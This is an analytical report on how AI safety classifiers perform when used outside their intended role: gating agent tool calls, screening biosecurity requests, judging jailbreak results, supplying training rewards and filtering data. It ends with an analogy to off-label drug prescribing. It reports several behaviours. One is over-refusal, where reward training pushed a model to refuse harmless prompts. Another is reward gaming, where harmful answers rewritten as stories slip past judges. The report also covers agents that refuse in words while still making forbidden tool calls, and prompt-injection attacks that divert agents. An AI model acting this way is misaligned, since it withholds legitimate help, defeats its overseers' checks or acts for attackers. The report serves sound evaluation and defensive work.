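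The written reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard makes its mistakes easier to follow. One threat was disguised as a gene-editing construct for improving crops, and the model relied on that description without checking the sequence. It classed the purpose of the malaria gene drive as defensive but still flagged the request. This was partly due to LatchBio's policy, which exempted defensive work only if it gave no "meaningful uplift" towards biological weapons or dual-use pathogens. The model treated a specific engineering design as giving such uplift, which is a strict but not absurd reading of the policy. A different policy might have produced fewer refusals, but better wording seems less likely to have exposed the disguised construct.

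WildGuard sometimes failed to produce a verdict. Given hundreds of letters of genetic code, it repeated "Harmful transcription: no" or invented sequences. If the software around the guard blocks a request only when it finds the word "yes" in the expected place, it will let all of these requests through.

LatchBio concedes that the tasks lie outside what some of these guards were trained on, and that only Llama Guard 4 lists biological weapons among its categories. It tested them anyway because biological weapons are a central worry for many AI companies and it thinks safety classifiers should be tested against every kind of threat. Those are fair reasons to run the test, but a WildGuard user who never handles genome files can ignore the result. Neither of the two policy-conditioned guards beat the program that accepts everything, and this counts more against them because applying a customer's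 biosecurity policy is within their stated use.

The test covers only classifiers that read incoming requests. Commercial AI services also use other safeguards, such as checks on the model's answers, so these figures don't measure how often a threat would get through a complete system.

### Actions by AI agents

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured commands such as "send this file to this address". A guard can inspect each call before it runs, but the same call may be safe or unsafe depending on who asked for it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email that the agent reads while working for someone else, and the agent obeys it.

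Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested Llama Guard 3 on two sets of items. On 60 hand-picked tool calls, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted calls. On items from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to divert agents from banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, it flagged 54% of 35 injected instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of 97 ordinary user tasks. Ray concludes that a list of harmful content carries over only partly to the rules an agent should follow.

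The AgentDojo items were bare instructions, without the tool call or the instruction's source. An order to forward an invoice can look the same whether the user or an attacker wrote it, so no guard could have sorted all of these items correctly. Supplying the context helps, but only if the model can use it. In a separate experiment, Ray gave three small general models pairs of identical calls in which only the source of the instruction differed. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, rated the unauthorised version as riskier about 97% of the time. A 3-billion-parameter model did so 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

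*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) did give the guard context: the user's request, everything the agent has done so far and the tool call it proposes next. The steps come from three existing benchmarks: AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful; Agent Security Bench (ASB), which includes injections and harmful tools; and AgentDojo. The table shows recall, then the false-positive rate implied by the reported accuracy and recall. Borderline steps count as unsafe.

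| Model | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% / 18% | 15% / 8% | 22% / 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 85% / 31% | 8% / 3% | 2% / 1% |
| GPT-4o, a general model | 96% / 78% | 60% / 29% | 100% / 62% |
| TS-Guard, built for this task | 97% / 46% | 94% / 4% | 89% / 7% |

Both content guards work tolerably when the user's request is itself harmful, which is close to what their makers trained them for. But on AgentDojo, Qwen3Guard caught only 6 of 352 unsafe steps. Its accuracy was still 71% because most steps in the set are safe, and labeling every step safe would have scored slightly higher. GPT-4o flagged every unsafe step but also 62% of the safe ones, which would make an agent nearly useless.

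TS-Guard's results may be somewhat inflated, because the same team built the guard and the benchmark, and trained the guard on other parts of ASB. But its training didn't include AgentDojo, and its 89% recall there is too far above 22% for inflation to explain the whole gap.

Llama Guard 3 catches 54% of the attacks from AgentDojo when it reads the attacker's instruction alone, and 22% when it reads a tool call in the middle of a long log. An operator who screens each call would get a rate closer to 22%. Readers would miss this difference if an evaluation reported only the benchmark's name.

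Classifiers struggle with agent runs partly because of the format. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, edited successful agent runs to introduce one of 12 faults, such as passing a secret key to a weather tool. They found that a model's success at spotting the faults correlated strongly with its skill with structured data (0.79) and hardly at all with its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. A good jailbreak score on a model card is therefore little help to someone choosing a guard for an agent.

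In the simplest version of the test, Llama Guard 3 passed 97.5% of the unedited runs but caught fewer than 7% of the faulty ones in 10 of the 12 categories. The low catch rates make the classifier look worse than it is, because several categories are ordinary software faults, such as calling an outdated tool, which no list of harmful content would cover.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that general models consistently outperform specialised guards. But in the same simple version, most of the general models flagged more than three-quarters of the harmless runs, and one flagged all of them. The general models did better when they had to sort each run into a broad category of risk or mark it as benign. Qwen3-14B, a general model, passed 14% of the harmless runs in the simple version and 84% in the sorting version. The wording of the task can matter as much as the choice of model, and users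 can't reword the task for a guard with a fixed list of harms.

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, tested three guards on matched pairs in which one version was unsafe. In one set of pairs, the messages and final action were identical, and only the description of the tool that the agent called differed. The guards picked out the unsafe version no more often than chance. When the unsafe version contained openly harmful content, they picked it correctly more than 70% of the time. These guards can therefore judge what a text says much better than whether an action fits its circumstances. AI agents have a related weakness. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found models that refused a request in words while making the forbidden tool call.

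The guards' internal activity contained some of the information. Using that activity instead of the guards' verdicts, Jiao and Anderson could rank up to 94% of the tool pairs correctly. NVIDIA's detector for poisoned data uses Aegis in much the same way. They then trained a small classifier on the internal activity of a general model. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, averaged 80.7 across six agent benchmarks, compared with 52.2 for Llama Guard 3 and 38.4 for Qwen3Guard.

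The gain shrank sharply on unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained the classifier on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, it averaged 62.6, barely ahead of the 61.1 for AgentDoG, an existing guard made for agents. Distribution shift affects purpose-built guards too, so a "built for agents" label would not be enough to tell whether a guard suits a particular agent.

### What the error rates mean in ordinary traffic

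Almost half of LatchBio's tasks were threats, and about a quarter of Ray's AgentDojo items were attacks. Harmful content is usually much rarer in real traffic. Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and that a guard has the rates from Ray's hand-picked set, 85% recall and 9% false positives. Out of 10,000 actions, the guard would flag 85 of the 100 harmful ones and 891 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 85 of its 976 flags would be correct, a precision of about 9%.

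With the AgentDojo rates, 54% and 10%, the guard catches 54 harmful actions and flags 990 harmless ones, for a precision of about 5%. If half of the actions were harmful, precision would be about 90% for the first pair of rates. The 7% column below roughly matches the share of toxic prompts in the ToxicChat test set, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which was made in partnership with NVIDIA and compares guards on chat prompts.

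| Recall and false-positive rate | 1% harmful | 7% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 9% (Llama Guard 3, hand-picked calls) | 9% | 42% | 90% |
| 54% and 10% (Llama Guard 3, AgentDojo instructions) | 5% | 29% | 84% |
| 76% and 55% (Llama Guard 4, biology) | 1% | 9% | 58% |

To reach 50% precision at a 1% base rate, the first guard would need to cut its false-positive rate from 9% to about 0.9%. Perfect recall, catching all 100 harmful actions, would raise precision only from 9% to 10%.

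A guard with low precision can still be useful. In the first example, it reduces the share of harmful actions among those that get through from 1% to about 0.2%. Whether that is worth 891 false alarms depends on what an alarm does. False alarms do little harm if they only add lines to a log that someone samples once a week, but if each one stops the agent, the interruptions add up over the steps of a task. An agent that needs 20 harmless tool calls, with an independent 9% chance of a false block at each, would finish without interruption about 15% of the time.

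Real agents can keep acting after a guard blocks them, so these rates can't predict the outcome exactly. Ray ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with and without a gate, using general models as judges. A 3-billion-parameter judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of proposed calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. A 7-billion-parameter judge with a more lenient threshold blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a drop that could be due to chance. In a smaller rerun, five attacks succeeded only when the stricter gate was on, because blocking one action had led the agent to take different ones.

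### Languages outside the training data

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what happens when users ignore the language limits on a model card. It tested guards in ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. The test data started with questions that health workers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries wrote to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules. Two other models then wrote a conversation that followed the policy and one that broke it, and Google Translate produced the versions in other languages.

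The F1 scores below compare three arrangements: everything in English, only the conversation translated, and both the conversation and the policy translated.

| Guard | All in English | Policy in English only | Nothing in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard | 37 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95 | 81 | 52 |

NeMoGuard, an NVIDIA guard trained on English, was useless in other languages. Its English score was already low, partly because NeMoGuard and Llama Guard 3 apply their own categories, while the test measures whether an answer broke a specific local rule. For these two guards, the drop in score from English to other languages is more informative than the English score itself.

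The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is directly relevant to moderating posts in Yoruba, a use OpenAI's label allows. The larger model's score fell from 95 to 52 when everything was in a local language, but only to 81 when the policy stayed in English. Writing the rules in English is therefore a simple precaution, though an awkward one for a team that works in Yoruba. The smaller model did better than the larger one in every column, so buying more computing power would not have helped.

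OpenAI reports that the larger safeguard model, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 85% of the questions on a general knowledge test correctly in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba. A model that understands a language less well is unlikely to apply rules in it reliably.

Translation errors may account for some of the drop. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded poor translations and dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka, whose translations scored close to zero. But native speakers reviewed only 20 examples in each of four languages, with one reviewer per language, and the team relied on an automatic quality score for the rest.

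The same problem occurs to a lesser degree in more widely spoken languages. *CultureGuard* (2025), which presents a multilingual guard, reports that an English-only NVIDIA guard averaged an F1 score of 64 on prompts across the test languages, while the multilingual guard built on the same base model averaged 85. The gap was narrower on answers, at 79 against 85. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents another multilingual guard, concludes that English benchmarks can't show that a guard's performance carries over to other languages. Its developers have a product to promote, but the African results support their conclusion.

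### A safety classifier used as a chatbot

OpenAI went further than most makers by testing gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, the use it advises against. To check that the models would still meet its safety standards, OpenAI sent them requests for content its rules forbid and had other language models grade the answers. It then compared the share of acceptable answers with the share from the ordinary gpt-oss models.

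Scores on the standard test differed little, but OpenAI warns that recent models get nearly everything right on it, which makes it a poor instrument for finding differences. The harder test uses long conversations that resemble real traffic. Some of its results for the larger model were:

| Category | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal or self-harm intent | 0.950 | 0.864 |
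| Self-harm instructions | 0.910 | 0.831 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.832 | 0.767 |
| Threatening hate | 0.898 | 0.828 |
| Personal data | 0.888 | 0.925 |

In the first row, the share of unacceptable answers rises from 5% to almost 14%. But in the standard test's combined category for self-harm, the safeguard model got a perfect score and the ordinary model got 0.995. A maker that had run only this easy test would have found nothing to warn about.

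Other results were mixed. The larger safeguard model was slightly better than its ordinary counterpart at resisting jailbreaks, while the smaller one was 1 to 5 points worse than its counterpart. The larger model was also much better at keeping its operator's instructions secret (0.993 against 0.832), but worse at obeying an order never to say a certain phrase (0.807 against 0.912). Some of the smaller differences may be noise, which is hard to check because OpenAI does not publish the number of conversations in each category.

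A test like this is a release-time control, even though it restricts nobody. The maker runs it while there is still time to retrain the model, delay the release or change the label. The maker doesn't need to know who the users are or get them to read anything. If the model is safe enough in the unintended use, people who ignore the label are still protected. If it isn't, the maker can replace a vague "not intended for chat" with a specific warning that cites the measured result.

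OpenAI used only part of this control. It released the models after the test and described the losses on the harder set as "minor degradations in certain categories". The self-harm figures are in a table in the technical report. A developer building a companion app who reads only the download page would not learn that the safeguard model gives almost three times as many unacceptable answers to people in crisis.

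A maker also has to guess which unintended uses matter. Chat was an easy guess for OpenAI, because it had made these classifiers from chat models and had the tests ready. Mistral could also have foreseen uses in biology, because Shieldstral, its policy-conditioned guard, accepts any safety rule a customer writes. Yet Mistral released it without publishing results on major biosecurity tasks. Using only 73 tasks, LatchBio found within days that Shieldstral's scores ranked routine research as more dangerous than threats. Mistral could have run a test of that size before the release and put the result on the model card.

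## Experiments on classifiers used as judges, training rewards and data filters

When a guard model screens live traffic, people notice some of its mistakes, such as when a user complains about a blocked question or a moderator finds a threat that got through. When a guard scores answers for a research paper, rewards a model in training or filters a corpus, it makes thousands or millions of decisions that nobody reads individually. Its errors show up later as a wrong percentage in the paper, odd behavior in the trained model or a gap in the data.

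Many of the errors that researchers have found in classifiers depend on which model wrote an answer, the style of the answer, or whom a text is about. Such errors can change a ranking, and collecting more data doesn't remove them. Random errors would do limited damage, because they would affect every model in a comparison about equally.

### Judges on contested answers

Researchers usually measure how well a model resists jailbreaks by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Reading every answer takes a lot of work, so an automated judge decides which ones count as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with human raters, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and answers from four open models under various attacks. People rated 6,642 answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more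 counted as harmful.

They then drew a balanced subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and HarmBench's own classifier judged these answers with an average accuracy of 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures).

The paper attributes the judges' errors to three kinds of distribution shift. Attacks can distort a model's answers until they no longer resemble the harmful text the judge was trained on. Models also write differently from one another. On answers to undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for a larger Gemma model. Finally, harm is harder to recognize in some subjects, such as subtle propaganda, than in others, such as explicit violence. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70%, though selecting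 requests this way inflates that figure.

Moving the threshold would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers, JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Using a panel of judges would not solve the problem either, because on some requests the judges were almost unanimous and wrong. This is a problem for studies that let several guards vote, as *Self-Mined Hardness* did. The HarmBench classifier's results are the hardest to reconcile with relying on labels, because its makers built it to judge answers to these very requests, so its use here was on-label.

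The near-chance accuracy applies to contested answers, not to a whole evaluation. To save labour, the researchers had people rate only answers that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The raters agreed that 1,437 of these 6,642 answers were harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Rating only flagged answers excluded most of the plain refusals, which are common in a real evaluation and which any judge should get right.

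Many results still depend on contested answers, because evaluators typically count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of its attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently. After 100 harmless answers, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The researchers correct for false alarms by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate fell to last place after the correction.

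### The effect of style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and changed only their style by having a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Human annotators who hadn't seen the original labels gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels as the originals. The judges' labels changed more. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each judge missed.

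| Judge | Original wording | Rewritten as a story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |

There were only 50 harmful answers, so WildGuard's increase amounts to five more misses, and Llama Guard's small improvement isn't meaningful. Llama Guard's false alarm rate also rose from 12% to 18%. The HarmBench classifier's misses rose from 6 to 18, which is harder to attribute to chance. Bulleted lists made all four judges slightly more accurate.

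Suppose two models each give 50 harmful answers, one in plain prose and the other in a literary style. At these rates, the HarmBench classifier would count 44 of the plain answers as harmful but only 32 of the literary ones, and a paper would report the second model as safer. Wording can mislead guards in other ways too. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that WildGuard's training data contains no answer labelled both harmful and a refusal, and that several guards rely on refusal wording when judging harm.

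### When judges agree

WildGuard did much better on an easier task. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for safety testing, used GPT-5.2 as its main judge and WildGuard to check for any quirks specific to GPT-5.2's model family. The two agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 answers to direct harmful requests, and WildGuard raised only two false alarms.

High agreement is easy when nearly every answer is a refusal. GPT-5.2 found full compliance in about 3% of these answers, so a program that called everything safe would have agreed with it about 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

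kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

WildGuard and GPT-5.2 agreed with a kappa of 0.65, which is respectable on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The published figures also imply that WildGuard missed about half of the 36 or so answers that GPT-5.2 counted as full compliance. WildGuard therefore helped confirm that GPT-5.2 wasn't flagging answers as harmful indiscriminately, but as the only judge it would have put the success rate at about 1.7% instead of 3.1%.

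WildGuard and GPT-5.2 agreed less often on multi-turn conversations. On a sample of 290 answers, they agreed 62% of the time if only full compliance counted as harmful, and 78% if partial compliance counted too. WildGuard flagged 59% of the answers, while GPT-5.2 flagged 35% under the first definition and 69% under the second. Most of the disputed answers were fiction or role play that gave the user part of what they wanted.

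People find these cases hard too. Two annotators who labelled the same 50 answers reached a kappa of 0.56 under the strict definition and 0.69 under the looser one. WildGuard's kappa with human labels was 0.44 under the looser definition, on a different sample of 140 answers. The shortfall comes partly from WildGuard's errors and partly from disagreement that also occurs among careful readers.

A change of language can be worse. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open guards on about 35,000 answers to requests in Chinese, most of them worded to hide their purpose. The guards caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe answers, and WildGuard, whose model card lists only English, caught the fewest. WildGuard's accuracy was 82%, but labelling every answer safe would have scored about 80%, because about 80% of the answers were safe.

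About 20% of the answers were unsafe according to the reference labels. Based on the guards' error rates, a paper using WildGuard as its judge would have reported about 7%, and one using PolyGuard, which wrongly flagged 69% of the safe answers, would have reported about 64%. The true rate is uncertain because other AI models supplied most of the reference labels, with experts checking samples. But the ninefold gap between the two guards doesn't depend on those labels.

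### Guards as rewards

Using a flawed classifier as a training reward changes the model itself, not just the description of it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* demonstrates this with a 4-billion-parameter model, trained on a reward of 1 if the guard labelled its answer safe and 0 otherwise. According to WildGuard, the share of safe answers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of refusals from 13% to 97%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers the whole set, the model refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts.

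This could have happened even if the guard made no errors, because refusals are safe and the reward depended only on safety. To fix this, the team rewarded helpfulness, as scored by a second model, and capped the reward at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe answers. Refusals then fell to 5%. WildGuard rated 98% of the resulting answers safe, but a much larger general model rated only 87% safe, so a team that relied on WildGuard alone would have reported hardly any unsafe answers.

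Rewards can also push a model toward the cases that a guard judges worst. A common approach is to reward a model for lowering the guard's estimate that its answer is unsafe. Suppose the guard blocks everything above 0.5. Training might shift an answer that scores 0.6 to 0.45, where it gets through although the guard is still unsure about it. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose a method they call Boundary Guidance, which pays the model for staying away from the threshold on either side:

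R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, u is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model, and t is the probability of "unsafe" according to the guard, Llama Guard 2. In an example with invented scores, an answer with t = 0.03 gets a bonus of 0.47, one with t = 0.45 gets 0.05, and one with t = 0.97 also gets 0.47.

An answer that is almost certainly harmful therefore earns the same bonus as one that is almost certainly safe. The equal bonus makes sense because the guard stays in place after training. It blocks the clearly harmful answer, so no user sees it, and lets the clearly safe one through.

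Ball and Haupt prove a general version of the argument. The system shows answers that score below a threshold and blocks those that score above it. As the score rises, showing an answer becomes less worthwhile and blocking it becomes more worthwhile. If showing and blocking are worth the same at the threshold, the system does worst there, and never does worse as the score moves further from it in either direction. One sufficient condition for the argument is that the probability of harm rises with the score.

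They fine-tuned four models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4.1 rate each model's output with the guard in place. Average harmfulness fell for all four, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.14 to 0.03 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Helpfulness rose significantly for two models and didn't change significantly for the other two. Using GPT-4.1 avoided scoring the models with the guard used to train them, but the ratings were still automated.

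In a variant without the helpfulness term, the three larger models did about as well as before, but the smallest learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness score dropped from 2.13 to 1.40. Refusing is an easy way to get a confident "safe" rating. Using a weaker guard, ShieldGemma 2B, cut the helpfulness score of the 7-billion-parameter model from 2.99 to 2.10.

Another variant went further in favouring clear cases by rewarding the model for more obviously harmful answers to prompts that a classifier labelled unsafe. Such answers should be easier for the filter to catch, but it missed too many of them. Harmfulness rose for three of the four models, reaching 0.27 for the largest, and all four became less helpful. The standard formula also rewards clearly harmful answers, though less directly, and the main results cover the model and guard together, so anyone who published such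 a model without its guard would need to test it again.

Boundary Guidance also has no defence against a guard that is, in Ball and Haupt's words, "confident but wrong". If the guard gives a type of harmful answer a score of 0.03, that answer receives nearly the full bonus and then passes the filter. In ordinary moderation, the same error lets such an answer through whenever somebody happens to write one, but training also reinforces these answers, so the model can come to produce them more often.

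The results on style give a rough idea of how this could happen. If a team used the HarmBench classifier as a reward, with 1 for "safe" and 0 for "harmful", then based on the classifier's miss rates, a harmful answer would earn 0.12 on average in its original wording and 0.36 when told as a story. Training could then triple the average reward for harmful answers by teaching the model to tell stories, without making it any safer.

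### Guards as data filters

Developers often filter training text with classifiers made for moderating comments, such as Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit trained on comments from online forums. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how this filtering affects models. They trained 28 models on differently curated versions of two public datasets. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, which was small even then. On the web dataset C4, the mildest toxicity filter removed 2% of the data and the strictest removed 39%.

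Models trained on more strictly filtered data wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning for that task. The models that recognised it best were trained on data from which the least toxic documents had been removed. A company building a guard model may therefore get a worse one if it starts from a base model trained on heavily filtered data.

Toxicity filtering also hurt unrelated abilities. Average scores on question answering fell by 2.7% under the strictest filter. Longpre and colleagues note that having less data may explain the drop, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a filter for low-quality text removed 54% of C4 and still improved the same average by 0.7%.

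The reduction in toxic output is less certain than it looks, because the researchers measured it with Perspective, the same classifier they had used to select the training data. If Perspective misses some kind of abuse, that abuse would stay in the corpus and go uncounted in the model's output. The recognition tests don't have this problem because they used separately labelled datasets.

Recent studies support the trade-off, with qualifications. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites further evidence that some toxic text in training makes models safer, because they learn what to avoid, but predicts that filtering will remain useful for especially harmful material. Filtering out a subject seems to work differently from filtering out a tone. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models that had seen little medical text could still distinguish medical questions from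 others and learn to refuse them, provided the filter removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that cleaning the corpus substantially reduced toxicity, made the models' writing slightly worse and had a negligible effect on other tasks.

Filters can also change who appears in the data. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and then ran seven common filters on samples of web pages. They matched the names in each sample to a database of 10.8 million people and counted how many mentions each filter removed. The table gives results for five of the filters. "Post-colonial" is the paper's term and includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

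| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

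FastText removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men, and profanity-check did so more than four times as often. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically increase the under-representation of women. The overall change was small, with women making up about 21.5% of the mentions before the FastText filter and 21.4% after it. The loss is more serious for particular groups, since pornographic actors accounted for the most removals among Western women. A model trained on the filtered data would learn slightly less about these people, which is an unintended effect of the filtering.

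The quality filters removed far more text and affected men more, so women's share rose to about 25% under the OpenWebText version. These filters can't replace a toxicity classifier, because they kept more than two-thirds of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The toxicity classifiers aren't interchangeable either. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged, so two developers who both report filtering for toxicity may have removed largely different text.

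An audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that filtering training data with a safety classifier can remove many harmless documents. The researchers ran a classifier over a training corpus and re-examined 975 documents that it had rated as severely harmful. They confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. The false alarms included source code, website registration records and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle dangerous chemicals. A developer who deleted every document with the top score would have removed this safety advice. The researchers instead kept the flagged documents and added written reflections to them, which makes a false alarm less harmful.

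Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of harm filtering in the reports for ten of the models they surveyed, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and they describe many of the recent accounts as generic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), for example, says that automated filters removed sexual content and personal data, but it doesn't name a classifier or give an error rate in its section on data filtering.

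### Checking a classifier in its new job

A repurposed classifier needs testing against human labels on the kind of text it will classify in its new role, because results from another setting are a poor guide. WildGuard matched the human labels on 93% of the original answers in *Know Thy Judge*, but on 73% of the human-labelled multi-turn answers in *MUSE*. *Which Words a Model Fears* sets a good example by checking its instruments against human labels for the exact question it studied.

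The sample should include answers that the judge passed as well as answers that it flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged answers, which is enough to estimate StrongREJECT's precision but not how many harmful answers it missed. Harmful answers may be so rare that a random sample contains almost none, so Wang and colleagues included more of the rare cases and then weighted the results back to their natural frequencies. A small sample also leaves recall uncertain. Even if a judge catches 90 of 100 harmful answers, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 83% to 94%.

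Once evaluators know the judge's recall r and false-positive rate f, they can correct a published score. If the judge flags a share m of all answers, the estimated true share of harmful answers is

b = (m − f) / (r − f).

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. Suppose a judge has a recall of 65% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If it flags 14% of answers, the corrected estimate of the true rate is 15%. The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the models being compared, as the style experiment suggests they can. Evaluators therefore need labelled answers from each model, not one pooled sample.

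Yang and colleagues propose that evaluators of any safety judge report at least its recall, false-positive rate and precision, how they counted uncertain verdicts, how many outputs they couldn't interpret, and how often the judge disagreed with the reference labels in each category. On the Chinese answers, Qwen3Guard's recall rose from 45% to 60% when its uncertain verdict, "Controversial", counted as unsafe instead of safe. Yang and colleagues also advise against using the same models to create the reference labels and to validate them.

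When a guard supplies the reward, checking it once before training isn't enough, because training changes the answers it has to judge. People should also read a sample of the final model's answers, especially those with the highest rewards, and its replies to harmless prompts. When a guard filters data, they should read both what it removed and what it kept, broken down by subject and by the people mentioned. Reading 975 documents takes little work compared with training a language model, and it was enough to show that the classifier's most serious warnings were nearly always wrong.

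## Off-label prescribing: evidence from patient records

Doctors prescribe drugs off-label every day, and some health systems record both the reason for a prescription and what happened to the patient. These records cover thousands of uses, compared with a handful in each classifier experiment, and can help show whether off-label use is itself a good predictor of harm.

### How common it is

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) give a widely cited US estimate in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*. They used national data from 2001 on 160 common drugs and classified each pairing of drug and diagnosis as approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or no support. About 150 million uses, or 21% of the total, were off-label, and 73% of those had little or no support. Poorly supported off-label uses therefore made up about 15% of all use of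 these drugs.

The off-label share varied widely between drugs. It was 83% for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, and 81% for amitriptyline, an old antidepressant. According to a summary of the study by AHRQ, a US health research agency, only 4% of off-label use of psychiatric drugs had strong support.

Estimates also depend on which of a patient's conditions are considered. In *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025) analysed about 1.6 million US prescriptions from 2016 to 2021. They found that 25% were off-label if a prescription counted as on-label whenever the patient had any condition the drug is approved for, and 44% if only the condition linked to that prescription counted.

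In the same data, 54% of prescriptions went to patients with at least one condition listed as a contraindication for the drug. The list of contraindications is broad (omeprazole, a common drug for stomach acid, has 17 entries), so many of these prescriptions may have been reasonable. The share was higher for on-label prescriptions (56%) than for off-label ones (49%). A doctor can prescribe a drug for an approved use even when the label lists one of the patient's conditions as a contraindication.

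Rates are often higher for children, whom drug trials tend to leave out. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* (Chansky, Price and colleagues, 2022) cites a US study in which 62% of children's outpatient visits led to an off-label prescription. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population*, a review of studies from 2012 to 2022, reports rates that vary widely by setting, from 3.3% outside clinics in Italy to 94% in an Irish intensive care unit for newborns. For cancer drugs, Chansky and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 75%, while Blankart and Lichtenberg cite a rate of 41% from a study of US data from 1997 to 2007.

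The evidence for psychiatry is less clear-cut. Vijay, Becker and Ross (2018), in *Patterns and predictors of off-label prescription of psychiatric drugs*, found off-label prescriptions at 12.9% of US psychiatric visits, below the 21% for medicine in general. They counted conservatively, leaving out patients with more than one diagnosis and treating a visit as on-label if at least one of the drugs was approved for the diagnosis. *Off-label prescription of psychiatric drugs by non-psychiatrist physicians in three general hospitals*, a German study, gives an off-label rate of 16.6% among all patients and 45.1% among those who received psychiatric drugs.

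The share of off-label use supported by evidence varies even more. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* (Liang and Cai, 2025) collects Chinese hospital surveys. In these, evidence was insufficient for 1.3% of the off-label use of intravenous immunoglobulin, an antibody treatment, and for all of the off-label use of a herbal tablet made from *Tripterygium*. *Trends and off-label use of botulinum toxin type A*, a study of Chinese neurology, classed about 90% of 3,425 off-label prescriptions as supported by evidence. The researchers didn't all use the same standard of evidence, but that alone can't explain differences this large. So one can't infer much about how well doctors understand a use from the fact that it is off-label.

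### The Quebec cohort

The most informative study for this question is *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (2016), by Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues. They followed 46,021 primary care patients in Quebec who started 151,305 prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. Boggs reported for Reuters Health, in *Adverse events more common with off-label drug use*, that 17,847 of the prescriptions (11.8%) were off-label and that 80.9% of those lacked strong scientific evidence.

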